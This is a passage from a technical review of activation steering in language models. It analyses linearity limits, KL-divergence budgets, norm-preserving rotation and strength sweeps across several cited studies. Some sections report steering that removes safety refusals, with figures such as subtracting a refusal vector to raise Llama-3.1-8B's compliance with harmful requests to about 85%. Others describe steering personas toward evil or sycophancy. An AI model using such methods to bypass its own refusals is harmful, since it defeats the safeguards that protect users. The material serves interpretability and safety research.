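This regulariser limits the push, (ω − 1) ⊙ h + b, only indirectly. If ω is 1.1 for one coordinate and b is zero, the push is 0.01 when the coordinate's value is 0.1 and 10 when it is 100, but the penalty is the same. Changing fewer coordinates doesn't guarantee a shorter push either. Changing 100 coordinates by 10 each gives a push of length 100, and so does changing 10,000 by 1 each. The regulariser also shrinks the parameters that remain, so the pushes probably did get shorter, but we can't work out by how much from the number of changed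 coordinates.

#### What the LinEAS penalty improved

LinEAS reduced toxic continuations in Gemma-2-2B from 4.0% to 0.73%, while Linear-AcT, an earlier method that fits similar maps one layer at a time, reduced them to 1.6%. Rodríguez and colleagues turned the regulariser off for this comparison, so the result supports training the layers together but does not show whether the regulariser helps.

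They tested the penalty in a separate experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of activations that the maps changed fell from nearly 100% to about 1%. Toxicity stayed about as low as before, while perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both improved. This is good evidence that a sparse intervention can have fewer side effects.

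The penalty also helped slightly when they combined concepts. They trained maps for five concepts, such as elephants and fishing, on Gemma-2-2B and applied them in pairs. Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of sentences with Linear-AcT, 16% with LinEAS without the penalty, and 19% with it. Asking for both concepts in the prompt instead gave 17%. Most of the improvement over Linear-AcT therefore came from joint training.

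Sparsity could help here by bringing the combined push from two maps closer to the sum of their separate pushes, an effect that has little to do with the model's curvature. If we apply T₁ and then T₂, the combined push differs from that sum by (ω₂ − 1) ⊙ (push from T₁), which is zero in every coordinate that only one of the maps changes. The two changes can still interact in the later layers, as in the earlier gated MLP example. The experiments measure toxicity, perplexity and the presence of concepts, but not whether the response is proportional to the push.

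### A budget for the change in the output

We can limit how much the push changes the next-token distribution instead of limiting the push itself. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) derive a steering strength from a maximum KL divergence. They want to shorten the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They collected 50 pairs of solutions, each with one by the model itself and a shorter one by GPT-4o. The steering vector is the average difference between the final hidden states for the short and long solutions.

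The derivation starts by bounding the KL divergence in terms of the change in the logits, Δz. For two distributions produced by a softmax, the KL divergence is an integral of ΔzᵀFΔz along the straight line between the two sets of logits, with weights that add up to ½. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ never has an eigenvalue above ½, whatever the probabilities are. Therefore

KL ≤ ½ × ½‖Δz‖² = ¼‖Δz‖².

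Unlike the local approximation ½α²Var(M), this inequality holds for changes of any size.

The next step bounds Δz. For a steering vector v of length 1, let a = ‖Jv‖ be the length of the first-order change in the logits per unit of strength. Let L be the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes, measured from the starting point, as the hidden state moves along v. For positive strengths, the first-order change has length aα and the remainder is at most ½Lα², so

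KL ≤ ¼(aα + ½Lα²)².

Setting the right-hand side equal to a budget B and solving for α gives

α = (√(a² + 4L√B) − a)/L.

With a = 2, L = 4 and B = 0.04, the largest strength is 0.17. Ignoring curvature would give 2√B/a = 0.20.

To calculate the strength α, the paper expands the square, drops the α⁴ term and solves the resulting cubic equation, which gives 0.172 in the example. This is slightly too large because the dropped term is positive, so the paper multiplies it by a safety factor, 1 − Lα/(4a), and gets 0.158. Solving for α directly gives 0.171, which meets the budget without a safety factor.

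#### Why a KL budget isn't a linearity tolerance

Curvature lowers the permitted strength, but the response at that strength may still not be close to linear. The next table varies L while a = 2 and B = 0.04 stay fixed.

| L | Permitted strength | First-order change in logits | Largest remainder | Limit on relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.171 | 0.342 | 0.058 | 17% |
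| 40 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 100% |

All three rows meet the budget because it limits only the total change in the logits, not how much of that change is nonlinear. If a = 0 and L = 4, the paper's rule still allows a strength of 0.45, even though the whole effect is then nonlinear. To control linearity as well, we can also require α ≤ 2τa/L and use the smaller of the two strengths. For a tolerance of τ = 10%, this would lower the strength from 0.17 to 0.10 in the second row and from 0.10 to 0.01 in the third.

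The bound can also greatly overestimate the KL divergence. If all 100,000 logits rise by 0.01, no probability changes and the KL divergence is zero, but ¼‖Δz‖² is 2.5. The bound therefore limits a vector that raises every logit by a similar amount to a much lower strength than necessary.

#### From the bound to a working strength

Azizi and colleagues estimate both constants from 50 hidden states. They set a to the median of ‖Jv‖ across these states, so about half of the states respond more strongly than the rule assumes. They set L to the 95th percentile of a second derivative along v, calculated at each state, which excludes the most curved cases. The bound requires the largest curvature along the whole path, so estimating it at the starting point removes the guarantee, as it does for the radius based on three derivatives.

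The derivation assumes that the steering vector v has length 1, but the method defines v as a plain average of differences between hidden states, which need not have length 1. Anyone applying the rule must either rescale v to length 1 or include its length in the bound on the remainder.

In the experiments, the budget was 0.001 and the strengths were between 0.275 and 0.50. With this budget, the bound limits the length of Δz to 0.063, so a token's probability could rise from 0.50 to only about 0.52. That seems a very small change for steering that cut one 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems from 2,610 to 850 tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged at 89%.

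The small budget applies to each token, so the changes can add up. Over 4,000 tokens, about the average length of one model's unsteered answers on a harder mathematics test, a divergence of 0.001 per token totals 4. The derivation covers a push on only one hidden state, but the method steers every generated token, and later tokens attend to the hidden states of earlier ones. The actual divergence could therefore exceed the budget even if a and L were exact. Measuring the KL divergence at the chosen strengths would show whether it does.

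The paper's evidence for the rule comes from a sweep on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the strength rose from 0 to 0.5, the answers became shorter, and accuracy began to fall noticeably near the strength the rule had selected. This suggests the rule can find a useful setting. But the evidence is a single curve for one model and one dataset, and a good trade-off between length and accuracy doesn't show whether the logits responded linearly.

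### Staying near familiar activations

Some methods base their limits on hidden states that the model produces on ordinary prompts, because later layers may handle a hidden state badly if it is unlike any they received in training. Similarity to ordinary hidden states is a different condition from linearity, because the spread of those states doesn't determine the slope or curvature of a readout.

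Suppose a hidden state is a single number that usually lies between −3 and 3, and the readout is tanh. A push from 0 to 3 stays within that range, but the first-order approximation predicts a change of 3 in the readout when the true change is 0.995, a relative linearity error of 67%. The same can happen in real models, as with the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found between the hidden states of real prompts.

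A linear prediction can be accurate even for a push that is very unusual compared with the normal variation in the hidden states, as long as the readout is nearly straight over that distance. This can happen in a direction where the hidden states vary little. For example, if their standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, a push of 0.05 is five standard deviations.

#### In-Distribution Steering

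Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the largest strength that keeps the hidden state among those for examples of the desired behaviour. They first reduce the hidden states to the main directions in which the examples vary, keeping 40% of the variance. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the examples with the behaviour. This distance counts a movement as larger in directions where the examples vary less. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the examples with the behaviour lie.

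The squared distance is a quadratic function of the strength α, so the method can find the largest permitted α with the quadratic formula. If no α brings the hidden state within the limit, the method uses the α that brings it closest. It repeats the calculation for every token at each layer where the steering vector separates the two sets of examples well enough.

An example in two dimensions shows how this differs from keeping the push small. Suppose the examples are centred on (0, 0) with equal variance in every direction, and the limit is a distance of 2. A hidden state at (−5, 0), steered along the first axis, enters the permitted region at a strength of 3 and leaves it at 7. The method sets the strength to 7, which moves the hidden state across the region to the far edge. Steering a hidden state at (−5, 3) along the same axis never brings it into the region, so the method sets the strength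 to 5, which moves it to (0, 3). In both cases, the length of the push depends on where the hidden state starts and has no separate cap. The test also ignores movement in the directions that the first step discarded.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. In open-ended generation, it had the best average steering score on every model. Its text was less fluent than that of contrastive activation addition at a fixed strength of 1, which had lower average perplexity on all six models. The two methods did about equally well at getting Gemma-2-2B to answer requests it had refused, correcting 92% and 93% of the answers that lacked the target behaviour.

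MERA, a method that adjusts the strength using a linear classifier, corrected only 1% on that task and often produced repetitive nonsense. Its average strength was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for In-Distribution Steering. The researchers attribute the collapse to excessive strength, which is plausible. However, they set MERA's threshold on a spam-filtering dataset, so the threshold may have been wrong for this task. On another task, In-Distribution Steering had a higher average strength than MERA, yet its text didn't collapse. Loosening the distance limit slightly improved steering in Gemma-2-2B, so the 95% limit doesn't mark a point where steering stops working.

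#### A radius from the nearest average

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) presents MARS, a method for steering models that accept images and video towards refusing unsafe requests. MARS computes a refusal direction from text prompts by subtracting the average hidden state for accepted requests from the average for refused ones. For an image, it first subtracts the average hidden state for randomly coloured images from the image's hidden state, which removes a component that images share regardless of their safety. It then steers only if the result has a positive component along the refusal direction.

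The method sets the length of the push to r, the distance from the hidden state to the nearer of the two averages. D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r a trust region and argue that movements within it stay in the part of the space that the data cover. But the method makes every push exactly r long rather than treating r as a maximum. It also gives longer pushes to less familiar inputs, whose hidden states are farther from both averages.

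For example, if the average for accepted requests is at (0, 0) and the average for refused ones is at (10, 0), the refusal direction lies along the first axis. A hidden state at (5, 0) has a radius of 5, and the push takes it exactly to the average for refusals. A hidden state at (5, 12) is farther from both averages and has a radius of 13. Its push takes it to (18, 12), which is farther from the average for refusals than where it started. The calculation doesn't use the slope or curvature of a readout. Unlike a trust-region algorithm, the method also doesn't check a prediction and shrink the radius if the prediction fails.

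MARS increased refusals. In Qwen3-VL, the refusal rate rose from 14.2% to 78.5% for unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% for safe ones. In InternVL 3.5, refusals of safe images rose more, from 0.5% to 10.3%. Accuracy on two tests of general ability hardly changed in four of the five models, but in Qwen3.5 it fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on one test and from 35.6% to 24.5% on the other. The researchers tested the method without its centring step, its choice of layer, and its condition for steering, but they didn't replace the radius with a fixed push length in any of these tests, so we can't tell how much the radius contributed.

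#### A check on individual coordinates

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, uses the data to check a push rather than to choose it. At the highest strength for a Qwen model, 94.2% of the coordinates of the steered hidden state lay within three standard deviations of their usual averages. The paper presents this as confirmation that the steered state remains in distribution. But if the coordinates were normally distributed, about 99.7% would lie within that range without steering, so the 5.8% outside it would be roughly 20 times the expected share. Checking coordinates one at a time can also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

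The paper also reports the relative push, which was 0.09 to 0.14 for this model. For a push at right angles to the hidden state, these values give a relative linearity error of about 4% to 7% from normalisation alone. This estimate is better evidence about linearity than the coordinate check, although it leaves out the curvature of attention and the MLPs. *Rule vs. Consequence* also reports that the effect kept increasing with strength throughout the tested range. This rules out a reversal in that range but doesn't establish linearity, because a tanh curve keeps increasing well past the point where a linear prediction fails.

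## Is keeping the activation's norm fixed the same as keeping the change small?

No. The norm of a hidden state is its length, and a hidden state can turn to face any direction without changing length. If we rotate h through an angle θ, it moves from one point to another on a circle of radius ‖h‖. The push is the straight line between the two points, so its length is

‖Δh‖ = 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2).

| Angle of rotation | Length of push, relative to h | Relative linearity error from RMSNorm alone |
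|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 8.7% |
| 30° | 0.52 | 26.8% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 57.7% |
| 90° | 1.41 | 100% |
| 180° | 2.00 | infinite |

The last column compares the true change in the normalised vector with the Jacobian times the actual push. The error is tan(θ/2), the same as for an added perpendicular push that turns h through the same angle. A tolerance of 10% therefore allows rotations of up to about 11°. At 180° the push lies along h, so the Jacobian predicts no change, although the vector has reversed.

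Comparing the length of h before and after steering would show nothing unusual in any of these rows. It can also raise a false alarm, because a push of 0.1‖h‖ along h changes the length by 10% but leaves the normalised vector unchanged.

### Adding a vector and rescaling

One common procedure adds a steering vector to the activation and then rescales the result to the activation's original length. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues use it in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025). Their method adds one vector for each attribute, such as truthfulness or lack of bias, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 sets each vector's strength for each token. They then rescale the steered hidden state so that only its direction changes. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also rescales, to stop the hidden state from drifting away from ordinary activations as steering gets stronger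 or accumulates over tokens.

To find the first-order effect of rescaling, let ĥ be the unit vector along h. Only the part of a small push that lies along h changes its length at first order, so the length of h + αv is approximately ‖h‖ + αĥᵀv. Dividing by this length and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives

‖h‖(h + αv)/‖h + αv‖ ≈ h + α(v − (ĥᵀv)ĥ).

To first order, rescaling therefore removes the part of the added vector that lies along h and keeps the perpendicular part. For example, let h = (10, 0). Adding (0.3, 0.4) and rescaling changes h by about (−0.01, 0.39), close to the first-order result of (0, 0.4). Adding (3, 4) and rescaling changes h by about (−0.44, 2.94), much further from the first-order result of (0, 4).

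The linear prediction for a rescaled method should use only the part of v perpendicular to h. Using all of v adds the term α(ĥᵀv)Jĥ to the prediction. This term shrinks only in proportion to α, so reducing the strength doesn't make the relative error small unless changes along h don't affect the readout.

Rescaling also adds its own curvature, because the change in the activation is no longer exactly proportional to α, as it is with plain addition. Adding a perpendicular vector of length t‖h‖ and then rescaling shortens the component along h by about ½t²‖h‖. Rescaling also makes steering vectors interact even when they are at right angles to h and to each other. If two such vectors are each half as long as h, adding the second reduces the first one's contribution by 9%, because the sum is longer and has to be shrunk more to restore the original norm.

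If RMSNorm follows immediately, rescaling has no effect on what the next attention layer receives, because RMSNorm sets the length itself. *Angular Steering* therefore describes any change made before RMSNorm as effectively norm-preserving. Rescaling the steered hidden state also can't undo a large change in its direction, because rescaling changes only its length.

### Rotating within a plane

The other common procedure chooses the angle directly. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates h towards a steering direction, in the plane that contains both, by a chosen fraction of the angle between them. If h starts perpendicular to the steering direction, rotating it by half the angle turns it 45° and changes it by a vector of length 0.77‖h‖. Rotating by the full angle makes every steered token's activation point in the same direction.

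Strong rotation can make a model's answers much less informative even when the activation's length stays constant. In a sweep on Llama-3.1-8B, You et al. raised the upper limit on the fraction from 0.5 to 1. The truthfulness score of the model's open-ended answers rose from 59% to 97%, but their informativeness score fell from 92% to 12%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept rising, so a test with fixed answers would not have revealed the loss of informativeness.

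*Angular Steering* instead rotates within one fixed plane for all inputs. Only the part of h that lies in this plane moves, so the formula for the push uses the length of that part. If that part is a tenth as long as h, even a half-turn moves h by 0.2‖h‖. So we can't compare an angle reported for a fixed plane with the angle through which the whole hidden state turns.

Reflections also preserve the norm. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects hidden states associated with unwanted behaviour across a separating plane and then adjusts their angle. A reflection moves a hidden state by twice its distance from the plane, which can be a large change.

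Rotation worked better than addition in some experiments. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took safety directions for several kinds of harm, removed the part of each that lies along h, and rotated the last prompt token's hidden state towards their combination. When they replaced the rotation with an added perpendicular step, the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely fell by 1.6 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

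The result of such a comparison depends on how we match rotation and addition. Adding a perpendicular step as long as the arc of a 60° rotation turns the hidden state by only 46°, so addition could do worse just because it turns the state less. To isolate the effect of the norm, we need to compare hidden states that point in the same direction but have different norms.

### Why length still matters after RMSNorm

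If steering lengthens the hidden state h without turning it, the next attention layer produces the same update, but the skip connection adds that update to a longer vector. Suppose the update is perpendicular to h and a fifth of h's original length. It turns the original hidden state by 11.3°, but turns one twice as long by only 5.7°. The length of h therefore affects the model by changing how far later blocks' updates turn the hidden state, and so the direction that the next normalisation receives.

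The same balance applies when we steer at several layers. Suppose we add the same vector at five layers, where the vector is perpendicular to the original h and half as long, and ignore the blocks' own updates. Without rescaling, the hidden state grows to 2.7 times its original length and turns through 68°. Rescaling after every addition keeps the hidden state at its original length but increases the turn to 77°, because each new push acts on a shorter hidden state.

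### Separating angle from length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied the activation's angle and length separately. They steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. They steered toward truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic text, using two datasets for sentiment.

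They first asked where the model stores information about these concepts. Linear classifiers did about as well on hidden states scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while classifiers given only the length were close to chance. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.4% on the scaled states, 92.5% on the originals and 53.4% with length alone. This supports steering by direction, but length could still affect how well the model writes even if it carries no information about sentiment.

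The steering experiments set the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the steering vector to the same target for every token. One method kept the hidden state's original length, and another multiplied it by a number between 0.9 and 1.2. To measure damage, the researchers divided the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia passages by the unsteered model's. The angles in the table assume that the hidden state starts perpendicular to the steering vector. The other figures are averages from the study, with the task gain in percentage points.

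| Target cosine | Angle | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Task gain, original length | Task gain, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the length by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The task gain varied by at most 2.5 points across all the tested lengths. The longest setting had the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons at this strength, so the finding that greater length lowers perplexity here is well supported. But a model whose perplexity is 83.5 times normal is already badly damaged. At a cosine of 0.3, which gave most of the available task gain, the length hardly mattered.

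Making the hidden states longer also made the change larger. If a hidden state h starts perpendicular to the steering vector, reaching a cosine of 0.7 with that vector requires a change of 0.76‖h‖ at the original length and 0.85‖h‖ at 1.2 times that length. Plain addition, with the strength chosen separately for each token, requires a change of 0.98‖h‖ to reach the same direction. When steering was strong, addition also did much less damage than rotation at fixed length, which was the most harmful of these methods even though it made the smallest change.

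Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length provides capacity, so a strongly steered hidden state of fixed length has less room for the rest of the context. Geometrically, rotating h at fixed length until its cosine with the steering direction is 0.7 shrinks its original content to 71% of its former size. Increasing the length by 20% raises this to 86%, and plain addition leaves it at 100%. The size of this content matters because later blocks add their updates to it. The experiments don't test this mechanism directly, and the researchers call capacity only one possible interpretation in their forum post about the study, *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*.

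Another comparison complicates the explanation. According to the paper, when the researchers used one steering strength for all tokens, rescaling after addition changed the results very little, but the forum post says it made the text worse. Rotating every token through the same angle also preserved length but did much more damage at high strength. The paper attributes this to differences in how far each token turns.

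Hidden states with very large norms may be part of the reason. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's hidden state can have a far larger norm than the others. Adding a steering vector at a fixed strength barely rotates the hidden states with the largest norms, while steering by a fixed angle rotates them as much as any other.

A smaller experiment kept the hidden state's length and its cosine with the steering vector constant, and rotated the rest of the hidden state by 0.2 radians (about 11°). Perplexity rose by about 22%, and by 32–43% when the rotation followed the directions in which hidden states vary most. Two hidden states can have the same length and the same concept strength and still affect the model differently.

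The study is good evidence about fluency, at least for one layer and one way of finding steering vectors. It doesn't test linear prediction, because the researchers didn't calculate a Jacobian or compare the measured changes with a first-order estimate. Lower perplexity means the steered model predicts ordinary text better, which could happen whether or not its response is close to linear. The task gains level off and then fall as the angle grows, so they aren't proportional to it, but they are averages over datasets and partly depend on sampled text. A direct test would change the activation by different amounts in a fixed direction, and compare the change in the logits with the Jacobian times the actual change in the activation.

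### When to preserve the norm

The best argument for preserving the norm is that adding αv to the hidden state h changes its norm by different amounts for different tokens. The squared norm of h + αv is ‖h‖² + 2αvᵀh + α²‖v‖², so the change depends on the norm of h and its angle to v. You et al. found that the average norms for truthful and false answers differed by less than 1% at each layer, so changing the norm seems unnecessary for steering towards truthfulness. These arguments apply when the hidden state's direction represents the concept, and they matter most when repeated additions would make the hidden state's norm much larger.

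These results don't show that the hidden state's length must stay exactly the same. At the layer where Aparin and Gaintseva steered, the standard deviation of that length at the last prompt token was about 6–9% of the average in Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma, so a small change is well within ordinary variation. Letting the length grow makes sense when the turn is large and the model still needs the rest of the hidden state. For a small perpendicular push, it hardly matters whether the length is kept fixed, because adding a push 0.1 times as long as the hidden state lengthens it by only 0.5%.

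For linear prediction, either choice needs a separate limit on the size of the steering change, like the caps in the previous section. With rotation, the natural quantity to limit is the angle by which the whole hidden state turns. The 11° limit for a 10% error from RMSNorm is only a starting point, because attention, the MLPs and the readout add more curvature.

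## Does steering that works stay inside the linear range?

Steering that works often leaves the linear range, although direct comparisons are rare because most steering experiments measure only behaviour. A linear prediction can fail long before steering stops being useful. Steering can also damage the text while the chosen readout still responds linearly. To tell these cases apart, we need to vary the steering strength and record the behaviour, the text quality and a continuous readout at each strength.

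### Limits that a sweep can reveal

Such a sweep can locate three points:

- The **linearity limit** is the largest strength up to which the relative linearity error stays within a tolerance on a stated share of prompts.
- The **behaviour threshold** is the smallest strength at which the behaviour has changed by a stated amount.
- The **degradation limit** is the largest strength at which the text still meets a stated standard of quality.

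Steering is usable at strengths between the behaviour threshold and the degradation limit, provided the threshold is lower. If the linearity limit is below the behaviour threshold, every usable strength is outside the linear range.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives working definitions for the last two limits. It sets the behaviour threshold at a 10-point rise in a model's refusal rate, because different phrasings of a prompt moved the rate by only 3 to 4 points in pilot runs. It counts an answer as degenerate if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above e⁵ (about 148) under the unsteered model. At one layer, this filter removed about 24% of the data.

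A study that removes degenerate answers should also report how many it removed. For example, if steering turns 40 of 100 answers into refusals and 50 into gibberish, refusals make up 40% of all answers but 80% of those left after the gibberish is removed.

Without a measure of quality, we can't interpret a low behaviour score either. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), only 20% of a Qwen model's 313 answers were coherent at a steering strength of 3, and 1% at a strength of 5. The score for misaligned behaviour was low both when steering was too weak to have much effect and when it was strong enough to make the answers incoherent.

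*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) swept strengths from 1 to 20 for many personas and traits. The traits usually became more pronounced at first and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. For most personas, the overall slope of the trait score against strength was negative. A line fitted to a whole sweep can therefore slope downwards even if the vector works as intended at low strengths, so its slope is not a reliable estimate of the slope at zero.

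### A sweep of compliance and refusal

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed sweeps in *Genesis Steering*. They calculated each steering vector as the difference between the average hidden states for refused and accepted requests, scaled it to length 1, and applied it at layer 16, at the last prompt token and every generated token. Adding the vector encourages refusal, and subtracting it encourages compliance.

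The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 100 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, with one such vector subtracted from its activations. Another model judged whether each answer complied. A separate check counted an answer as degenerate if it got stuck repeating itself, so an answer could be both compliant and degenerate. The last column gives the possible range for how many answers were compliant and not degenerate.

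| Nominal strength | Compliant | Degenerate | Compliant and not degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – |
| 2 | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 4 | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| 6 | 53% | 0% | 53% |
| 8 | 85% | 2% | 83–85% |
| 10 | 91% | 29% | 62–71% |
| 12 | 74% | 77% | 0–23% |

Compliance at first rises more than proportionally with steering strength. A strength of 4 raises it by 14 points over the unsteered model. A proportional forecast from that result would predict an increase of 28 points at strength 8, but the actual increase is 83. Compliance falls between strengths 10 and 12.

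The compliance column alone suggests that 10 is the best strength for this vector. But the share of usable compliant answers is already lower at 10 than at 8, and at 12 at least half of all answers are both compliant and degenerate. If we require a 10-point change in behaviour and allow at most 10% degenerate answers, the usable strengths in the table are 4, 6 and 8. (Bodin and colleagues also treat strengths with more than 10% degenerate answers as inadmissible.)

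Some vectors have almost no usable range. Raising the strength of another vector from 6 to 8 on the same requests increased compliance only from 14% to 17%, but increased degenerate answers from 4% to 47%. A random vector had little effect on compliance even at a strength of 12, where it produced 9% compliant and 7% degenerate answers. The behaviour threshold and the degradation limit, like the linearity limit, therefore depend on the steering vector's direction as well as its length.

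Adding a vector to encourage refusal can cause a similar reversal. In Tülu-3-8B, which is built on the same base as the Llama model, one vector raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% without steering to 5%, 25% and 89% at strengths of 2, 4 and 6. At strength 8, refusals fell to 73%, and degenerate answers rose to 36%, from 2% at strength 6.

### Why a refusal rate can't locate the linear range

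A judge labels each answer as a refusal or not, so the outcome for one prompt changes abruptly. Bodin and colleagues also had the model choose the most likely token at every step, so each prompt gives one fixed answer at each steering strength. The derivative of the outcome at zero strength is therefore normally zero, and a first-order approximation would predict no change in the refusal rate at any strength.

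The rate still rises fairly smoothly because different prompts change at different strengths. Suppose the model complies with prompt i when a logit gap is positive, and the gap is exactly

α − αᵢ.

This gap is linear at every strength, and the answer changes when the strength reaches αᵢ. If the αᵢ are normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 2, the compliance rates at strengths 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 are 2%, 16%, 50%, 84%, 98% and nearly 100%. Up to a strength of 8, these rates are within 3 percentage points of the measured ones, even though this hypothetical model has no linearity error.

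If we replace the gap with α³ − αᵢ³, each answer still changes at α = αᵢ, so the compliance curve is identical. But the slope of this gap at α = 0 is zero, so a first-order approximation there predicts no change in the gap at any strength. The same compliance curve can therefore come from a gap that is linear at every strength or from one that has no linear range.

The imaginary models don't reproduce the fall in compliance at a strength of 12. That fall is evidence that strong steering does something other than steadily widen the gap in favour of compliance. But 77% of the answers were degenerate, so we can't infer that the initial decision to comply reversed. The model may have started to comply and then got stuck in a loop.

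The shape of the curve depends on the prompts. The next table gives the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the researchers added a vector built from all of their examples. XSTest and OR-Bench contain safe requests that resemble harmful ones, while Alpaca contains ordinary requests.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 6 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 15% | 79% | 92% |
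| XSTest | 13% | 27% | 58% | 99% | 94% |
| OR-Bench | 32% | 75% | 93% | 99% | 100% |

On Alpaca, refusals barely change at first and then rise steeply. On OR-Bench, most of the increase occurs by a strength of 2, and the curve then flattens. The simplest explanation is that the OR-Bench prompts start closer to the point of refusal. The internal response might also differ between the benchmarks, but we can't tell from these rates. The small drop at the end of the XSTest curve coincides with 6% degenerate answers.

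Recording probabilities avoids the judge's threshold, but the softmax still makes probabilities a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 1%. Raising it to 50% requires increasing its log-odds by 4.6. Even if the log-odds respond exactly linearly to steering, a first-order approximation predicts that the probability will rise by only 4.5 percentage points, when it actually rises by 49. Steering that makes a rare response common therefore has to leave the linear range of that response's probability, but it can stay inside the linear range of the log-odds.

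To find where the linear approximation stops holding in an experiment like this one, researchers could record the difference between the logits of a typical first token of a refusal and a typical first token of a compliant answer. At the steering strength where each prompt's answer changes, they could compare the recorded difference with the linear prediction from its gradient.

### How far useful pushes turn the hidden state

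We can partly answer this from the size of the steering perturbation, even without a gradient. If we again assume that the hidden state starts perpendicular to the steering vector, most of the average task gain in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments came as the rotation increased from about 6° to 17.5°. Over that range, the relative linearity error from RMSNorm alone rises from 5% to 15%.

Shorter pushes can also work. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, they changed a model's moral judgements while the error from normalisation stayed below 10%, so normalisation alone doesn't rule out a linear explanation there.

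The actual push in *Genesis Steering* is 1.14 times the nominal strength in the Llama model and 1.36 times in Tülu, but we can't calculate the relative push without the length of the hidden state at layer 16.

The study shows why we shouldn't compare multipliers between unscaled vectors. In Tülu, two vectors with lengths of 5.9 and 2.8 both changed the answer to the median harmful prompt at a nominal strength of 5. The two pushes were equal in size, but the multiplier was 1.15 for the first vector and 2.40 for the second.

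### Steering at the edge of the linear range

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* compares the steering strengths that work with the radius of the linear range, which it calculates from three derivatives. The post's two applied tests gave opposite results.

#### Unlearning

The first test used SAEBench-Unlearning, which measures whether a model loses specific dangerous knowledge but keeps its general abilities. The standard method pushes the hidden state along ten directions, using the same fixed multiplier for each. The post's author replaced this multiplier with the radius and tried several tolerances.

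The standard multiplier was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. It removed the targeted knowledge and kept general ability above the required minimum. The strengths set by the radius removed less knowledge and left general ability below the minimum at every tolerance. Higher fixed strengths, 25 to 430 times the radius, also failed to preserve general ability.

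In this test, the useful strength was well outside the estimated linear range. If the second-order term dominates, the relative error grows in proportion to the strength, so at 3.1 times the radius, the error is 3.1 times the tolerance. With a tolerance of 50%, for example, it would be 155%.

It's less clear why shorter pushes would do more damage to general ability. One possible explanation, which the post doesn't test, is that the radius varies between inputs and directions, so some pushes may have been much longer than the reported ratios suggest. The formula gives a very large radius where the second and third derivatives are close to zero, even if a push of that size would harm the model.

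The radius limits the error of a prediction, not the size of the effect. If general ability falls by exactly 10 points per unit of strength, a linear forecast has no error at any strength, including those that make the model useless. We therefore can't tell whether a strength is harmful just from whether it lies inside the linear range.

#### Persona steering

The second test steered a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 15 prompts for each trait. It compared an adaptive strength, based on the radius, with the strongest fixed multiplier the author tried. For each prompt, a judge decided which answer showed the trait more strongly and which was more coherent. The adaptive strength won only if it was better on both.

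| Judge | Prompts on which the adaptive strength won on both measures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 of 45 (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judging its own answers | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 21 of 45 (47%) |

The size of the advantage depends on the judge. The fixed multiplier didn't necessarily win on the prompts outside the 47%, since the judge may have preferred a different answer on each measure. If the two measures were independent coin flips, the adaptive strength would win on both for about 11 of the 45 prompts. But the measures may be correlated, because incoherent text often expresses a trait poorly too, and two perfectly correlated coin flips would give about 22. Human ratings would help show which of the three judges is most accurate.

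The choice of baseline matters even more, because the strongest multiplier is probably too strong for many prompts. Traits often fade and coherence falls as steering gets stronger. In the StrongREJECT table, a fixed strength of 8 does better than 12 on both compliance and degeneration, without anyone having to calculate a radius. A fairer baseline would be the fixed strength that gives the best combination of trait and coherence on a separate set of prompts. The author describes the result only as an improvement over an aggressive push.

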